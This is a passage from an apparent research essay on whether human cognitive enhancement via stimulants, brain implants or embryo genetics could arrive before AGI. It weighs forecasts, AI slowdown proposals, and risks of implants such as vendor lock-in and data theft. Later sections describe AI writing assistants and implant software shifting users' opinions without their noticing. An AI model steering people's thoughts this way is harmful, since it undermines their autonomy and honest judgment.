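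An AI that can replace programmers may still be worse than experts at other work. Another of the group's forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. He thinks AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work would probably follow within five years. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

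A much larger panel expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

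Both forecasts could change substantially. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that AI Futures researchers moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The institute's panel may be too cautious about software. It predicted that AI would complete tasks of three to four hours with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

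### Which routes would arrive first

The table compares the timetables with two possible dates for AI that matches experts at mental work, 2032 (the fast view) and 2050 (the panel's median).

| Route | Available to healthy adults | Years late if AI arrives in 2032 | Years late if AI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stimulants, off-label | Now | 0 | 0 |
| Neuralink-style implant, off-label | 2030–2034 | 0–2 | 0 |
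| New drug entering trials in 2027, off-label | About 2035 | 3 | 0 |
| Implant approved for healthy people | 2042–2046 | 10–14 | 0 |
| Genetic changes before birth, one generation | 2052–2062 | 20–30 | 2–12 |
| Genetic changes before birth, two generations | About 2076 | 44 | 26 |

If AGI arrives as soon as the fast view predicts, only the weakest enhancement methods will be ready in time. Stimulants mostly help tired people, and a healthy speaker would communicate more slowly through today's implants than by talking. The panel's forecast leaves time for better implants and drugs, with about an even chance that AGI arrives before the first genetically enhanced researchers.

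Telepresence is available now, but it is unclear how long it will stay useful. The panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so remote operators could keep some jobs after AGI arrives, but only where robots still can't work by themselves.

### Could AI speed up the biology?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic and was once a biologist, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, AI might also find a drug that improves reasoning or solve the remaining problems in making embryos. It could also help researchers design better electrodes.

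But AI can't shorten childhood, so even if it finished all the laboratory work on genetic methods tomorrow, the first enhanced researchers would not start work until 2047 to 2052. Trials of implants and drugs also need time for slow side effects to appear. AI would help most with methods that change adults, such as drugs and gene editing in the adult brain.

A commenter on *New cause area* suggests building a safe superintelligent AI first and then asking it to develop human enhancement. That order might make sense if the goal is to help people understand what AI is doing, but it wouldn't work for Yudkowsky and TsviBT, who want enhanced people to make the AI safe.

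### Would a slowdown last long enough?

Amodei's September essay called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment. He doesn't propose using the time to enhance people, and the delay would help little with that. Two more years would be enough for an off-label implant even at NeuroPace's speed, but a new drug would still be a year late and genetic changes about two decades late.

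The measures Amodei has proposed so far would probably gain less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes, among other measures, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes this but estimates that it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by only 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own experiment with a 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks if the company continued it. These estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model and are very uncertain, but they would have to be too low by a factor of 50 or more for the waiting period to give the genetic route enough time.

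Lifland wants a pause in AI research followed by many years of internationally agreed slowdown. He thinks the agreement is probably necessary because America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Of the three, only Yudkowsky proposes an international shutdown designed to last until enhanced people could solve alignment. But he has said there is no time for genetically modified children to grow up, and he would look for changes that work in adults.

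TsviBT replies that speeding up enhancement would help even during a long and unreliable pause. Getting out of danger in 40 years instead of 50, he estimates, could lower the risk of extinction by about a percentage point. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of failing disastrously each year. The benefit is then

(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

This comes to about one percentage point if h is 10 per cent and about six if h is 1 per cent. His estimate is therefore reasonable if enhanced people would end the danger. But if h is 10 per cent, the chance of surviving 40 years is only 1.5 per cent, so making the pause more reliable would help far more.

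TsviBT also thinks visible progress on enhancement could make people less eager to gamble on AI, even before any enhanced child grows up. This would work only if they were willing to wait.

### Would cleverer people make AI safer?

Even if enhancement arrives in time, it could increase the danger from AI. TsviBT argues in a 2025 essay that enhancement would reduce the danger, partly because safe AI takes more understanding to build than dangerous AI, so extra intelligence should help safety more.

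He also expects social effects. Most people don't want anyone to build an AI that might kill them, and if everyone could use amplification, that majority would get better at restraining the rest. AI researchers can now dismiss critics who know less about AI than they do, but that would be harder if a large number of plainly cleverer people, who also understood AI better, told them to stop.

His follow-up gives reasons to expect the opposite. Suppose that at today's pace it would take ten years to build a dangerous AI and 30 years to learn how to align it. If amplification doubled the speed of both, the dangerous AI would take five years and alignment would take 15, so the dangerous AI would still come first. Politicians would also have five years to act instead of ten. Passing a law depends on ordinary people taking time to understand a danger and negotiate over it, which a few cleverer researchers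 can't speed up much.

Amplification might also undermine the pause in AI development that it needs. TsviBT distinguishes large training runs, which governments can detect by their chips and electricity use, from theoretical work done on ordinary computers. He thinks extra intelligence would speed up the theoretical work more, and governments would find that work harder to stop. AI companies might also hurry to finish before enhanced people could overtake or regulate them.

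Values might change as well. Early users of a controversial technology may be unusually willing to ignore others' caution, and some parents might push enhanced children into their own causes. Enhanced children who were persecuted might grow up caring less about society. Unenhanced people might decide they no longer had any say in the future and stop trying to influence it.

TsviBT's general reply is that fixing such problems takes brainpower too. But the added brainpower only helps if enhanced people fix the problems before making them worse.

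The size of the gain also matters. TsviBT's follow-up suggests that alignment benefits most from a few extremely clever people, while research to make AI more capable also benefits from many who are somewhat cleverer. By that reasoning, a drug that slightly improved everyone's thinking would help AI companies more than safety. Large gains during a firmly enforced pause are the most likely to reduce the danger. Without a pause, TsviBT's own objections to enhancement look about as strong as his arguments for it.

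### Unequal access and pressure at work

Companies selling an enhancement would have reason to sell first to the rich, who could pay the most for early access. Gordon and Seth warn that people who could afford an implant would add an intellectual advantage to their financial one. TsviBT wants genetic methods to be cheap, legal and available to anyone, and developed first in a liberal democracy.

A commenter on *New cause area* replied that inventors don't get to decide how a society uses their technology. The commenter expects that if Bulgarians enhanced their children and Romanians banned the practice, Bulgarians would treat Romanians as inferiors, as groups who believed themselves genetically superior have done before. TsviBT thinks the abilities of enhanced and other children would vary too much for a clear division to form. His view is more plausible for a gain of five IQ points than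 for the 50 he hopes for. Another commenter objected to discussing the subject at all because of its association with eugenics. TsviBT says he opposes government schemes that encourage some people to have children and discourage others.

Employers could pressure people into enhancement without forcing them. US Air Force pilots who took amphetamine on long missions signed a form that described it as voluntary. The form also said that a commander could judge pilots unfit to fly that mission if they refused the drug. With a pill, workers can at least stop when they change jobs. California bars anyone from forcing a person to have an identification chip implanted, but a brain interface isn't mainly an identification device, and a firm could promote the people who have one without forcing anyone to get it.

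### Who controls an implant after surgery

Some patients already depend on the company that made their implant. More than 350 blind people received artificial retinas from Second Sight, an American firm that stopped supporting the devices as it ran short of money. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that some users could no longer get repairs. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to regard it as part of herself. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she offered to buy the implant but had to have it removed.

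A healthy person who relied on an implant for their job would be in a similar position even if the company did well. The company could raise the subscription price or change the decoder overnight. If an update made the implant 5 per cent less accurate, its owner might miss a promotion, and they could not easily switch to a competitor.

Gordon and Seth also warn of "brainjacking", in which criminals break into an implant or steal its data. The data could reveal emotions to an advertiser or intentions to a blackmailer. Decoding errors could do harm too, for instance if a bank refused someone credit because software misread an idle thought as a plan to gamble. *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* raises the legal problem of relying on decoded speech as testimony or consent to treatment. A language model that turns an unclear signal into a fluent "yes" could be dangerous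 in either case.

The AI might steer the person, which would threaten their political relevance. Gordon and Seth point out that stimulating the brain can make someone want to move, and worry that finer control might let an outsider implant a specific intention. No current device comes close to that, but ordinary software can already influence opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their own opinions moved towards it in a survey afterwards.

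An implant that finished half-formed thoughts could have the same effect all day, and the user might not notice which ideas were the AI's. If millions of people used the same model, their thinking could also become more alike, which Gordon and Seth call a "mental monoculture". People can't catch the AI's mistakes if they make the same ones themselves.

### The rules that exist

UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It recommends that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and keep the technology affordable. It also advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. The standard addresses most of these problems, but it isn't binding.

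Binding laws mostly deal with data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator through a headset. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law covers the data only if a company uses it to identify people, so it might not apply to a firm that used the data to infer their moods. California lets people limit what companies do with the data. None of these state laws requires a manufacturer to keep an implant working.

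The European Union's AI Act goes further on manipulation. It bans systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, and its explanatory text mentions brain interfaces as one possible means. The Act also bans most software that infers workers' emotions from biometric data. The ban on manipulation would be hard to enforce for an implant, because a user who mistook the AI's suggestion for their own idea would have no reason to complain.
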